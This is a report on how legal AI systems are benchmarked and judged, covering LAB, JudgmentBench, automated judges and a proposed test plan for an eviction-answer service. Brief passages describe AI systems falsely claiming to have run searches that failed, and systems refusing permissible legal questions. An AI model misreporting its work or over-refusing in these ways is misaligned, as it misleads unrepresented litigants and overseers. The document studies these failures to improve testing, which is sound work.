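A public LAB task concerns the fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. The instruction, shown in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), is a single sentence telling the system to review the contracts and an internal memo for change-of-control and assignment provisions and to write a report for the deal team. A change-of-control provision typically lets the other party end a contract or alter its terms when the company gets a new owner. The instruction does not identify which contracts contain such provisions. It gives the name of the Word file, but the system has to decide what else the report should look like.

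The folder holds eight important contracts among other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan, which may or may not matter. Harvey planted nine legal issues in them. Under the Pinnacle license, for example, Crestview's sale would make an exclusive right non-exclusive. For each issue, the system's report should state the facts, rate the severity, estimate the money at stake and recommend what to do. The system also has to compare the contracts to reconcile their inconsistent definitions of a change of control, add up the total exposure and put all the necessary consents and waivers on one timeline. The task counts as complete only if the report meets all 57 criteria in the rubric.

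This is much closer to a lawyer's daily work than deciding who regulates the sale of a bike, but it still omits parts of working alone. The partner has already identified the question and the folder contains the facts, while the tenant supplies neither. LAB's output is also a draft for review, because Grupen and colleagues want firms to learn which work they can delegate to a system and then check. A partner who knows the deal may notice that the draft omits a contract, but nobody would catch the omission if the report went directly to the client.

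Longer tasks seem to measure something different from short ones. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested ten large models on both LegalBench and LAB. All ten scored between 76.8 and 84.3 percent on LegalBench, so it barely separates them. The top model on LegalBench came last on LAB, while DeepSeek V4 Pro went from last on LegalBench to the middle on LAB. Ten models are too few to establish a general pattern, but anyone who chose among these models for file-based work by LegalBench score would have chosen badly.

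A broad test can also have too few tasks in each field. The held-out set for LAB, which Harvey keeps private so that developers can't train on it, has 120 tasks for 24 practice areas, or five per area if Harvey divided them evenly. The private test portion of Legal Research Bench has 208 questions. Only 11 concern immigration, so each one is worth about nine percentage points of a system's score in that field. Its eight fields of law don't include housing. Such benchmarks can compare systems' general ability, but they provide very little evidence about any one narrow service.

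### What people without lawyers need

Few of these tasks resemble what an unrepresented litigant needs. *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants* (Bonardi and Branting, 2024) lists six tasks central to those needs and matches each with existing datasets, but the matches are loose.

| Task | Matching dataset | What the dataset tests |
|---|---|---|
| Providing general legal information | JEC-QA | Answers to set legal questions |
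| Eliciting the litigant's objectives and facts | LawBench, Consultation | Answers to requests for help, mainly under Chinese law |
| Identifying a legal remedy that could achieve an objective | LegalBench, Learned Hands | Whether a forum post concerns a given field of law |
| Assessing whether the facts, as the litigant tells them, support a claim | SARA | Applying tax statutes |
| Predicting the likely outcome | More than 30 datasets | Court decisions, often from one jurisdiction |
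| Drafting a petition or other pleading | BUILDNyAI | Identifying the structure of existing legal documents |

Only the datasets for predicting outcomes clearly test the task they are matched with. Answering a request for help is different from drawing out the facts behind it, and a system that can label the parts of a document may be unable to write one. Bonardi and Branting presented these matches as evidence that suitable datasets could be built, and called for researchers to build more.

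Some have since appeared. The consultation benchmarks in the previous section test whether a system elicits facts, and Shi and colleagues cover 13 practice scenarios with 850 questions, although under Chinese law. For general information, Stanford Law School's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* proposes criteria for judging answers to people's legal questions, based on interviews with members of the public and legal help experts. LAB tests drafting, but mostly of the documents that large law firms produce. A tenant's answer to an eviction claim is far shorter than a report on a $458 million acquisition, and a system that writes one well may not write the other well.

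*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites estimates that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. In New York's eviction cases in 2013, 98 percent of tenants had no lawyer. Yet benchmark questions usually present the facts in order and leave out irrelevant ones, so a lawyer has already done part of the work. In a small experiment for the same paper, Andrew Lou and David Shin added typing errors or sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions. Three older OpenAI models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed. A tenant is more likely to add three paragraphs about a broken heater, which are harder to dismiss than scenery because they might matter to the case.

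Bonardi and Branting call their list partial, and it ends with drafting. The tenant still has to file the answer, pay the fee or ask the court to waive it, get a copy to the landlord, and prepare for a hearing. A service that handled only the six tasks could produce an excellent answer that was never filed.

### Duties that most tests leave out

Legal questions leave out much of what a supervising attorney does. The attorney tracks filing deadlines, checks whether the firm already represents a new client's landlord, and knows which documents the local clerk will reject. Researchers have recently begun to test AI on some of these duties, usually one at a time.

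Deadlines deserve the most attention. Missed deadlines account for 28 percent of malpractice claims and 34 percent of damages, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026). *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether a model can determine from the facts of a case if a right has expired or the time for suing has run out. The hard part is often knowing when the period began. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a program that calculates deadlines for UK employment claims and returns "indeterminate" if it finds no starting event or several conflicting ones. The researchers count those results separately from wrong answers. Other tests should do the same, because tenants can ask the court when they know a date is uncertain, but have no reason to when a model confidently gives them a wrong one.

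Changes in the law also affect the tests, because a test with outdated answers could mark a system wrong for giving the current rule. *NitiBench+* (2026) reports an audit of 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them the reference answers cite statutes, but only nine record which version. The researchers also found that 2.3 percent of the citations in their own earlier benchmark of Thai law had gone out of date in two years, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage.

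An older version of a law often governs older events, so a model can't always rely on the newest text. If a state lengthened its notice period for rent increases in July, a landlord who gave notice in June may have complied with the law. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions on German statutes for *Asking For An Old Friend*, which tests whether models wrongly apply an older version or a newer one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) also tests whether models can identify the version that fits the facts.

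Professional ethics is harder to put into a prompt. *TRIDENT* (2025) uses the American Bar Association's rules of conduct to create requests that a lawyer should refuse. Every request is improper, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by pairing each improper request with a legitimate one involving the same people and circumstances. Its 3,433 pairs are based on the codes of 15 professions in Russia. Of the 14 model configurations tested, 11 complied with most of the improper requests. The models did best on rules that protect confidential information.

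The same researchers read 745 clauses of professional codes and found that a written answer could breach only 155 of them, about one in five. The rest concern what a professional does. Conflicts of interest often fall into that group, since someone reading a letter to the tenant can't tell that the same service wrote the landlord's notice last week. To test for conflicts, the designers would have to give the system a list of existing clients that includes the landlord and see whether the system checks it.

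A test must also check whether a system declines when it should and answers when it can. In an example from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The usual period is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. Answering "yes" fails the test. So does declining to discuss deadlines until a lawyer has looked at the case, because the system could have explained the 60-day rule. Bonardi and Branting would require a system to identify which task each query calls for and turn away queries for tasks it isn't certified to perform. A system can get this step wrong, and an evaluation that begins after it will miss the error. Drozdov and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether systems ask for clarification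 or defer to a person when they should.

There is less precedent for testing whether a system admits what it didn't do. A system may write that it checked for later decisions when its search actually failed. Legal Research Bench catches a related fault by rejecting any answer that cites an invalid link or a page that isn't the cited authority. In 4.3 percent of runs, the answer failed for this reason alone. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes CoCoBench, a Thomson Reuters benchmark that examines the finished document along with what the system cited and where it found it. Either check could miss a false statement about a search. A more direct method is to create a gap on purpose, for instance by removing an exhibit or making the case database return an error, and then check whether the system discloses the gap in its finished work.

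No benchmark appears to cover local court rules. These rules can determine which extra form a clerk expects or how a person may file, and they differ between courts in the same state. Testing them nationally would be a huge job, but a narrow service needs only the rules of the courts where it works. This is one of the better arguments for starting with a narrow service.

### How a score can mislead

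Even well-chosen tasks stop being a reliable test once a model has trained on them, a problem known as contamination. Bonardi and Branting's certification scheme relies on public datasets, and they acknowledge that contamination could make a system look more accurate than it is. They expected technical solutions soon, such as methods for making a model forget particular data. That seems optimistic, since some benchmarks are openly used for training. Harvey published LAB partly to help developers improve their models, and *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford course project, describes training a small model on LAB's tasks using rubric scores as the reward. A high score on tasks a model has practiced is poor evidence of how well it will handle a new client's work.

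Private tasks are the better protection. Vals AI publishes five of its 413 research questions, licenses another 200 and bases its reported results only on the remaining 208. A developer can still license the 200 and train its model on questions written by the same attorneys in the same style. This may teach the model some law, or only what those attorneys like to see in an answer.

Results on tasks from one jurisdiction can be misleading about performance in another. Bonardi and Branting give the example of predicting whether a court will grant a domestic protection order, where a benchmark from one state might be unreliable in another. How much this matters depends on the field. In the trailer question, a sample answer cites an Iowa decision to support its reading of Virginia law, which is reasonable because both states adopted the same uniform commercial provisions. Eviction law is not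 uniform in this way, so a system that had learned another state's deadline would be wrong in California, even if it scored well on that state's tasks.

Some tasks are broken. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) records that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from LAB's 120 held-out tasks and replaced one source document that didn't match its task. Because missing a single criterion fails the whole task, each unsolvable criterion made its task impossible to pass. If they fell in 17 different tasks, no system could have scored above 86 percent. Vals AI also fixed a fault that had kept the judges from seeing tracked changes in Word files, so a system could have edited a contract correctly and received no credit. Harvey's version tolerates a wrong file name for the finished document, while Artificial Analysis requires an exact match. Anyone using such a score to decide whether a system may work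 alone should find out how many failures came from errors in the legal work.

Who writes the tasks also matters. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) observes that Harvey, a dominant vendor, decided with its research partners what counts as good legal work, though it doesn't think this makes the benchmark unreliable. Thomson Reuters likewise uses CoCoBench to decide when its own product, CoCounsel, is ready. A vendor knows the work well and can pay lawyers to write tasks; Thomson Reuters says it has invested more than 15,000 hours. But a vendor will naturally think first of the work its customers buy. Independent companies now run LAB, which helps against favorable scoring, but they use tasks Harvey wrote, so Harvey still chooses what to leave out.

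### A test plan for one eviction service

Suppose a developer wants permission to run the service from the first section, which prepares answers to nonpayment evictions from private housing in California for tenants who received the papers no more than five court days ago. The service interviews the tenant, reads the papers, completes the answer form and explains how and when to file it, without a lawyer reviewing the result first.

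The test should start with real cases. Bonardi and Branting note that only a sample of the queries a system receives can show whether a benchmark is representative. The service has no users yet, so its designers could ask legal aid offices and court self-help centers in five counties for recent files, with the tenants' permission and without their names. Lawyers who don't work for the developer would turn the files into tasks and add the rare ones. The numbers below illustrate a reasonable balance, but how many cases each part needs depends on the threshold.

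| Part of the test | Cases | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 200 | A random draw from recent files that fit the service |
| Rare, high-stakes cases | 100 | Ten each of ten situations, such as an existing default judgment or a landlord who has shut off the water |
| Deadlines | 60 | Court holidays, conflicting dates, papers that arrived in different ways |
| Changes in law | 40 | Twenty pairs with the same facts before and after an amendment |
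| Handing over | 60 | Thirty pairs, with one case just inside the service's limits and one just outside |
| Professional duties | 40 | Twenty conflicts or improper requests, each with a legitimate twin |
| Missing papers and broken tools | 40 | Lost pages, failed searches, unreadable photographs |

In a simple deadline case, the tenant receives the papers on a Monday and the courts close for a holiday that Wednesday. The deadline is the tenth court day, a Tuesday 15 days after the papers arrived. In a harder version, the tenant says the papers came on Monday, but the file contains a text message about them from the Friday before. The deadline may then be one court day earlier. A good response points out the conflict and tells the tenant to file by the earlier date. Answering only "indeterminate" would be honest, but the tenant could file too late and lose the case.

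A handover pair might differ by one sentence, in which the tenant mentions that a housing authority pays part of the rent. The service should take the case if that sentence is absent. If it is present, the service should pass the case on and tell the tenant about the deadline and where to get help that day. To test professional duties, a tenant who has already described reading the three-day notice might ask the service to state that it never arrived. In the paired case, the notice really didn't arrive, and the service should say so in the answer. In another case, the landlord would be a client of the service. In the last group, page two of the notice is missing or the search for the county's local rules fails, and the service must not claim to have read the missing material.

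Every task should carry a date and identify the version of the law behind its model answer, so that reviewers know what to recheck when the legislature amends a statute. The criteria should include the forms and filing methods of the particular court. Before any system takes the test, two lawyers who didn't write a task should attempt it with the same papers. If neither can meet a criterion, that criterion goes back to its writer. The designers can publish the plan and ten sample cases, but they should keep the rest private and replace some after each round, because developers can learn what is in the test even from a list of failures.

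The table comes to 540 cases. Each question in Legal Research Bench took four attorney-hours. At that rate, writing and reviewing the cases would take 2,160 hours, or roughly a year's work for one lawyer. Case files full of documents would probably take longer. A second state would need its own ordinary cases, deadlines, amendments and local rules. Most of the material that could be reused there is in the last two rows of the table, which contain 80 cases.

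## Who judges the answers, and by what method

Once a system has worked through the 540 eviction cases, somebody has to decide which of its answers were good enough. Whether the tenant won is an unreliable measure. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or an unsympathetic court, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favors its side.

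Lawyers can read the answers instead, but even good lawyers disagree. For *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, three legal experts gave the same 50 answers marks out of ten, and their marks differed by almost two points on average. Seniority doesn't seem to make lawyers more consistent. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) measured how consistently people spotted issues in contracts, on a scale where 1 means complete consistency. Senior lawyers scored 0.72, junior lawyers 0.77 and staff at outsourcing firms 1, though the outsourcing staff may simply have all worked from the same checklist.

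Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Guha, Zhang and colleagues observe in *There is no free benchmark* that a brief's persuasiveness can depend on the opponent and the court, and that lawyers have no accepted measure of a good contract. They conclude that legal tests need more judges, so individual preferences average out. Averaging opinions makes sense for a question like whether the tenant should fight or offer a payment plan, but not for the filing deadline, which is ten court days even if many lawyers believe it is five.

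### One answer marked in two ways

The two main methods are rubric scoring and comparative judgment. In rubric scoring, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria written in advance. In comparative judgment, a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The organizers repeat this with many judges and pairs.

Suppose the tenant has told the service about the rent increase and asks what to do about the lawsuit. Answer A reads: "Your notice is defective. It demands $2,500, but the increase never took effect, so you owed $2,000. Without a valid notice, your landlord can't evict you. File an answer with the court and raise this defense."

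The rubric below follows the format of LEXRUBRIC, the Chinese benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful content.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the notice overstates the rent because the increase never took effect | 8 | 8 |
| States that the landlord needs a valid notice to evict | 5 | 5 |
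| Gives the deadline of ten court days | 10 | 0 |
| Tells the tenant to file an answer with the court | 7 | 7 |
| Warns that the landlord can serve a corrected notice | 5 | 0 |
| Gives a wrong deadline | −10 | 0 |

Answer A earns 20 of the 35 positive points, or 57 percent. The rubric shows exactly what is missing, but in the total, the omitted deadline looks like one fault among several, even though the tenant could lose their home because of it.

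Answer B reads: "You have ten court days from the day you got the papers to file an answer with the court. Say in it that the notice asked for too much rent. Your landlord can start again with a correct notice, so set aside the $2,000 if you can." On the same rubric it earns 22 points, or 63 percent, which is close to Answer A's score.

Suppose 12 housing lawyers compare the two answers and nine choose B. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to combine such choices, gives each answer a strength. B's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so nine wins out of 12 make B three times as strong as A. With more answers, the model puts them all on one scale, even if the lawyers never compared some pairs directly. This method needs no written criteria, but it doesn't record why nine lawyers preferred B.

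Good criteria are hard to write. Chen and colleagues required each one to test a single thing, but one criterion in their own worked example tests two. In the example, three creditors have claims on the same car. The model put the creditors in the right order and earned 26 points. But it got nothing for a criterion that required it both to state the priority rule and to cite the Civil Code article behind it, even though it had stated the rule.

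### What JudgmentBench found

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods directly. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that Harvey compiled to represent work at large law firms. Sixteen were transactional, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor, and 14 concerned litigation, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant. For each task, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. They generated 50 versions at each level so that the results wouldn't depend on a single draft.

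The judges were 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven came from two large law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, an attorney received one answer at each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

A good method should put the three levels in the intended order. The researchers pooled all the judgments on each task into one ranking and calculated its rank correlation with the intended order. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse, and swapping two neighboring levels gives 0.5. They also calculated a win rate, the share of individual pairs in which the higher-level answer came out ahead, which would be 50 percent with guessing.

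| Judge and measure | Rubric scoring | Comparative judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys, mean rank correlation | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Attorneys, win rate | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Attorneys, median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, mean rank correlation | −0.250 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, win rate | 42.7% | 59.9% |

Comparative judgment did far better in less than half the time. But the correlation of 0.908 overstates how reliable individual attorneys were, since one attorney's choice matched the intended order only 66.9 percent of the time. An average of 17 attorneys judged each pair of levels on each task. If 17 attorneys are each right at that rate, independently of one another, their majority is right about 93 percent of the time. A developer who replaced the panel with one lawyer would lose the accuracy gained by combining their judgments.

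Pooling judges improved rubric scoring much less, because adding judges can't reveal a difference that the criteria don't capture. Two answers from different levels earned the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

### Length, prompts and the supplied rubrics

The intended order is an assumption, because the levels reflect what the researchers asked Claude to write, and an answer written to be "excellent" may not be better law. An attorney with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic. But all six qualities rose and fell together, while a real draft may be thorough but imprecise. When the researchers mixed the qualities, comparative judgment kept a similar advantage, though only GPT-5.4 judged those answers.

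Length is a bigger problem. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, so always picking the longer answer would have scored far better than the attorneys did. Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the attorneys for 300 more comparisons. They kept the excellent answers and had Claude regenerate the weaker ones until they were longer than the excellent ones. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3 percent to 43.7 percent.

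A simple model separates the effects. Let L be the advantage that goes with length and Q the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points. If reversing the lengths changes only the direction of L, then:

- before the change, 50 + Q + L = 70.3;
- after the change, 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66 percent of the original advantage. With equal lengths, the excellent answers would win about 57 percent of the time, not much above the 54.2 percent with rubrics on the original answers. L isn't pure bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis and regeneration may have improved the weak answers. The follow-up also didn't repeat the rubric scoring. Still, the follow-up makes it much less certain than the main figures suggest that comparative judgment is better.

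The study also tested only the rubrics Harvey supplied, which had between two and 26 criteria. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of these rubrics and found that 80 percent concerned the six qualities, mostly completeness. A rubric that mainly counts the topics covered will miss differences in precision or judgment, and a better rubric might have narrowed the gap.

The seven attorneys with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher-level answer only 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent for those with four to seven years. The group is too small to support a firm conclusion, but these seven may have valued something that the instructions to Claude left out, such as brevity.

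### Turning a ranking into a pass mark

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show that the best answer is safe to use. If every answer wrongly gives a tenant 20 court days to respond, one of them will still rank first.

One solution is to add answers of a known standard. Before the test, a panel of housing lawyers could choose several answers they consider barely good enough to send to a tenant. The organizers would mix these with the system's answers, and the judges would compare them without knowing which were which. If the borderline answers have a strength of 1 and the system's answers a strength of 4, judges will prefer the system's answer 80 percent of the time.

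An answer could still beat a borderline one because it is clearer, even if it contains a fatal mistake. The judges should also check each answer against a short list of errors that make it unacceptable however well it is written, such as a wrong deadline or an invented form. They would then be using a rubric to decide whether an answer is safe and comparison to decide how good it is. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which rubrics guide the comparisons.

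Thomson Reuters' CoCoBench comes closest to using such an anchor. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reports that attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks and found it stronger than the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40 percent of them. But an excellent reference answer is a poor pass mark, because a system that falls short of it on most tasks could be good enough on all of them or dangerous on half. The attorneys also judged whether each piece of work was fit for professional use. Those judgments matter more for deciding whether to remove the supervising attorney, but Alexander gives no figure for them.

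A benchmark designed to rank systems can leave out questions that a pass-fail test needs. Chen and colleagues dropped questions whose rubrics still failed to separate strong models from weak ones, and kept 649 of 872. This makes the ranking clearer, but a test that decides whether a system may practice should keep any question that tenants often ask, even if every system scores the same on it. Chen and colleagues also warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is safe without human supervision in high-stakes decisions.

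### What helps a person without a lawyer

The criteria for judging an answer should depend on who will use it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* argues that tools for the public need different benchmarks from tools for lawyers. A lawyer knows how to check whether a later court has overruled a decision, but a person without a lawyer may treat the answer as the best guidance available.

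Margaret Hagan, who directs Stanford's Legal Design Lab, has studied what such people need. Hagan, in *Measuring What Matters*, describes research in which 46 members of the public tried AI legal tools and 21 legal professionals ranked criteria for a good answer. Four criteria emerged:

- **Accuracy:** the answer states the law correctly and explains the risks of using a right.
- **Actionability:** it gives steps the person can take.
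- **Empowerment:** it helps the person feel able to deal with the problem.
- **Strategic caution:** it doesn't frighten the person out of acting.

The risks matter because some rights are dangerous to use. Many states let tenants withhold rent if the landlord fails to make repairs, but a tenant who gets the procedure wrong may face eviction. An accurate answer that mentions only the right could therefore do harm. Both groups gave legal citations a low priority because most users don't read them, though a tenant can use one to show a landlord that they know the law. A rubric like LEXRUBRIC's, which can withhold points for a missing article number, may therefore suit law students better than tenants.

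Hagan found that the most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as wrong deadlines or court names, and that a partly true answer can be more dangerous than one that is completely wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Hagan's view that a slightly less precise answer can be better if it is more actionable. Hagan's example of a useful answer tells a tenant to respond within a short period, "often 7 days", and adds that the period may differ. Where the limit is five days, a tenant who relied on that answer could lose the case. A test should require the AI to give the exact deadline or ask a question that would establish it.

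Warnings are also hard to mark. One of Stanford Law School's published criteria is a disclaimer telling the user to speak to a lawyer, which lawyers and regulators routinely ask for. But Hagan found that too many warnings can discourage people from acting at all, and most of these people have no lawyer to consult. A better criterion would be whether the warning identifies a particular danger and a place to get help with it.

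### Choosing the judges

Hagan (2024) argues in *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI* that the public's own views should counterbalance what experts assume people need. But tenants can't tell when a deadline is wrong, so it makes sense to divide the marking. Housing lawyers could mark the law and the deadlines, and staff at court self-help centers could check the forms and filing instructions. Tenants could read an answer and then explain in their own words what they would do next, since even an accurate answer fails them if they can't do this.

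The lawyers should practice in the relevant field and state. Yang and colleagues let attorneys skip tasks outside their expertise, and they skipped the summary of a credit agreement 22 percent of the time. The panel for the eviction service should include some lawyers who represent landlords, because they know which defenses fail.

Independent testing is hard to arrange. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha and colleagues find that the organizations best able to pay for testing tend to have conflicts of interest. Vendors want to sell their products, and law firms may keep results to themselves as a competitive advantage. Academics and public bodies are more independent but often lack money or technical skill. A workable compromise would be for the developer to pay and a court or legal aid organization to choose the judges, whose fees wouldn't depend on the result.

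Judges also shouldn't know where an answer came from. As with live questioning, the person who set the problem shouldn't mark it. The organizers can put every answer in the same format, remove product names and shuffle the order. Style may still reveal that a machine wrote an answer, so the organizers should ask the judges afterwards to guess each answer's source. If judges gave lower marks to answers they thought a machine wrote, whether or not one did, the blinding failed.

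### Measuring agreement

A simple percentage can greatly overstate how well judges agree. Suppose two lawyers each mark the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Both mark 90 as safe and two as unsafe, and each marks four others as unsafe that the other lawyer marks as safe. They agree on 92 percent of the answers, but only two of the six answers each lawyer marks as unsafe are the same.

Each lawyer accepted 94 percent of the answers, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. The chance that both accept is 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.4 percent, and the chance that both reject is 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.4 percent. Together that is about 88.7 percent, after rounding. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges actually used:

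kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each lawyer had instead accepted half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 92 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, contains an extreme example. Its three annotators agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but their kappa was only 0.14. The paper attributes the low kappa to how little the ratings varied. That explanation is sound, but when nobody will review the work, rare failures matter most. In the example above, the lawyers agreed on only two of the ten answers that at least one of them rejected. Testers should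 report this agreement on rejected answers as well as kappa.

Narrower questions can improve agreement among judges. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) split answers into small legal points for reviewers to mark separately, which raised their agreement on correctness by 11 percent. But judges can also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. When lawyers disagree about a fact, such as a deadline, someone should look it up. When they disagree about strategy, both answers may be acceptable.

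### Automated judges

An automated judge is a language model that marks another system's answers. It can mark thousands of answers overnight, and testers usually check it by having lawyers mark a sample of the same answers. For the Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three models mark 341 rubric items. The models' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.71 to 0.73 with the attorneys' majority, while the attorneys' own kappa was 0.64. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 as the judge partly because its errors were fairly balanced, with 5.6 percent false passes and 7.0 percent false fails. Even small error rates add up when an answer must meet every criterion, because one wrong mark can change the result.

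Other checks have been less encouraging. Chen and colleagues and *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, compared their automated judges with three and four legal experts, respectively. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, collects many such results, including the LeMAJ and Swiss summary results below.

| Work marked | Agreement between automated judge and experts |
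|---|---|
| US legal research (Drozdov and colleagues) | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Chinese legal questions (Chen and colleagues) | Kappa 0.59 |
| Appeal judgments (*AppellateGen*) | Kappa 0.45 on one yes-or-no prediction; correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 on quality |
| Answers to legal questions (LeMAJ) | Correlation 0.26 on its own data, 0.70 on LegalBench |
| Summaries of Swiss court decisions (*SoK*) | Correlation 0.26 |

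Kappa and correlation aren't directly comparable, but the two best-supported judges both checked narrow yes-or-no criteria written by lawyers. Such a rubric supplies the correct answer, such as a deadline of ten court days, so the model only has to check whether the response gives it.

Some researchers report that automated judges outperform people. In LEXam, a group of models came closer to the average mark of two experts than the third expert did on 36 of 50 answers in one trial and 34 of 50 in another. But combining several models evens out extreme marks, which gives the group an advantage over any individual when the test is closeness to an average. For *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark on legal briefs, a qualified reviewer rated the automated judge's marks for one task at 4.9 out of 5 and the human assessors' at 3.1 to 4.3. The reviewer had co-written the paper, so the check was not independent.

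In JudgmentBench, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level answer in 89 percent of comparisons, while attorneys did so in 66.9 percent. Picking the longer answer every time would have scored 99.3 percent, so the model's lead over the attorneys may not reflect better legal judgment.

Automated judges may also favor their own kind of writing. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, tested follow-up questions for the Oregon State Bar's lawyer referral tool. GPT-5-nano helped to write the questions and also marked them. It passed 83.9 percent of the question sets from one version of the tool and 89.9 percent from a revised version with stricter plain-language rules. An attorney with client intake experience mostly disliked both versions, but preferred the earlier one by 79 to 64. That difference could easily be chance, but the attorney clearly didn't see the improvement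 shown in GPT-5-nano's marks.

A judge's leniency matters more for a pass mark than for a ranking. If a judge is equally lenient with every system, the ranking stays the same, but a system that deserves 78 percent could pass a threshold of 80. In the human rights study, Claude Opus 4.7 scored conciseness about half a point below the human consensus on a five-point scale, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored it almost half a point above. Outside law, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found its automated judge 6.4 percentage points more lenient than human graders.

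Testers can reduce these problems by swapping the order of the answers, comparing answers of similar length and using a judge from a different developer than the system under test. They should also plant known errors, such as a five-day deadline in an otherwise excellent answer, and count how many the judge catches. A second automated judge adds less assurance than it seems to, because models may make the same mistakes. When Chen and colleagues ranked 18 models with three other automated judges, the results correlated with those of their main judge at 0.996 or higher. The main judge's correlation with human experts was 0.886, although that comparison covered only six models.

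For the eviction service, lawyers could mark the answers themselves in a reasonable amount of time. If three lawyers each scored all 540 answers at the median pace of JudgmentBench's attorneys, the work would take about 128 hours in total. At 20 minutes per answer, the most that Yang and colleagues advised, it would take 540 hours, a quarter of the time needed to write and review the cases. The developer should therefore have lawyers mark the test that decides whether the system may work alone. Automated judges are better suited to the many trial runs before that test and, once the service is open, to selecting answers for a lawyer to read.

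## From individual marks to a pass or a fail

After the judges have marked every criterion, the testers need a rule for combining the marks. The criterion pass rate is the average share of criteria that a system's answers meet. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which an answer meets every criterion. The two rates can differ greatly. On November 19, 2026, Vals AI published both for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on LAB, Harvey's collection of law-firm assignments. The model met 96.3 percent of the criteria and fully passed 27.08 percent of the tasks.

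### Scores on LAB and Legal Research Bench

Harvey published its first results in May in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, fully passed 7.1 percent of tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the benchmark, and 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. The newest leaderboard is Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which also checks each finished document for claims that conflict with the source files or have no basis in them.

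| Board | Date (2026) | Leading model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues | May 26 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Not given | 7.1% |
| Artificial Analysis, v1.0 | July 7 | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| Vals AI, v1.1 | November 19 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.08% |
| Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | December 3 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8%, after the extra check |

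These versions differ in their judges, their software and sometimes their tasks, so the rise from 7.1 to 27.08 percent isn't a reliable measure of progress. None of the five models that Harvey listed in May is on the November board. An overlap might have shown how much of the rise came from the new version. Scores for current models also differ between boards. Meta's Wonder Full scored 23.33 percent with Vals AI and 13.1 percent with Artificial Analysis, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.25 and 15.0 percent.

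Some publications give only one figure. In the report on Thomson Reuters' Thomson model, Chen and colleagues list a LAB score of 86.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. In July, Artificial Analysis reported that the same model met 91.1 percent of criteria and passed 7.5 percent of tasks. The 86.9 percent is therefore almost certainly a partial-credit score, and reading it as the share of assignments the model completed would be a bad mistake.

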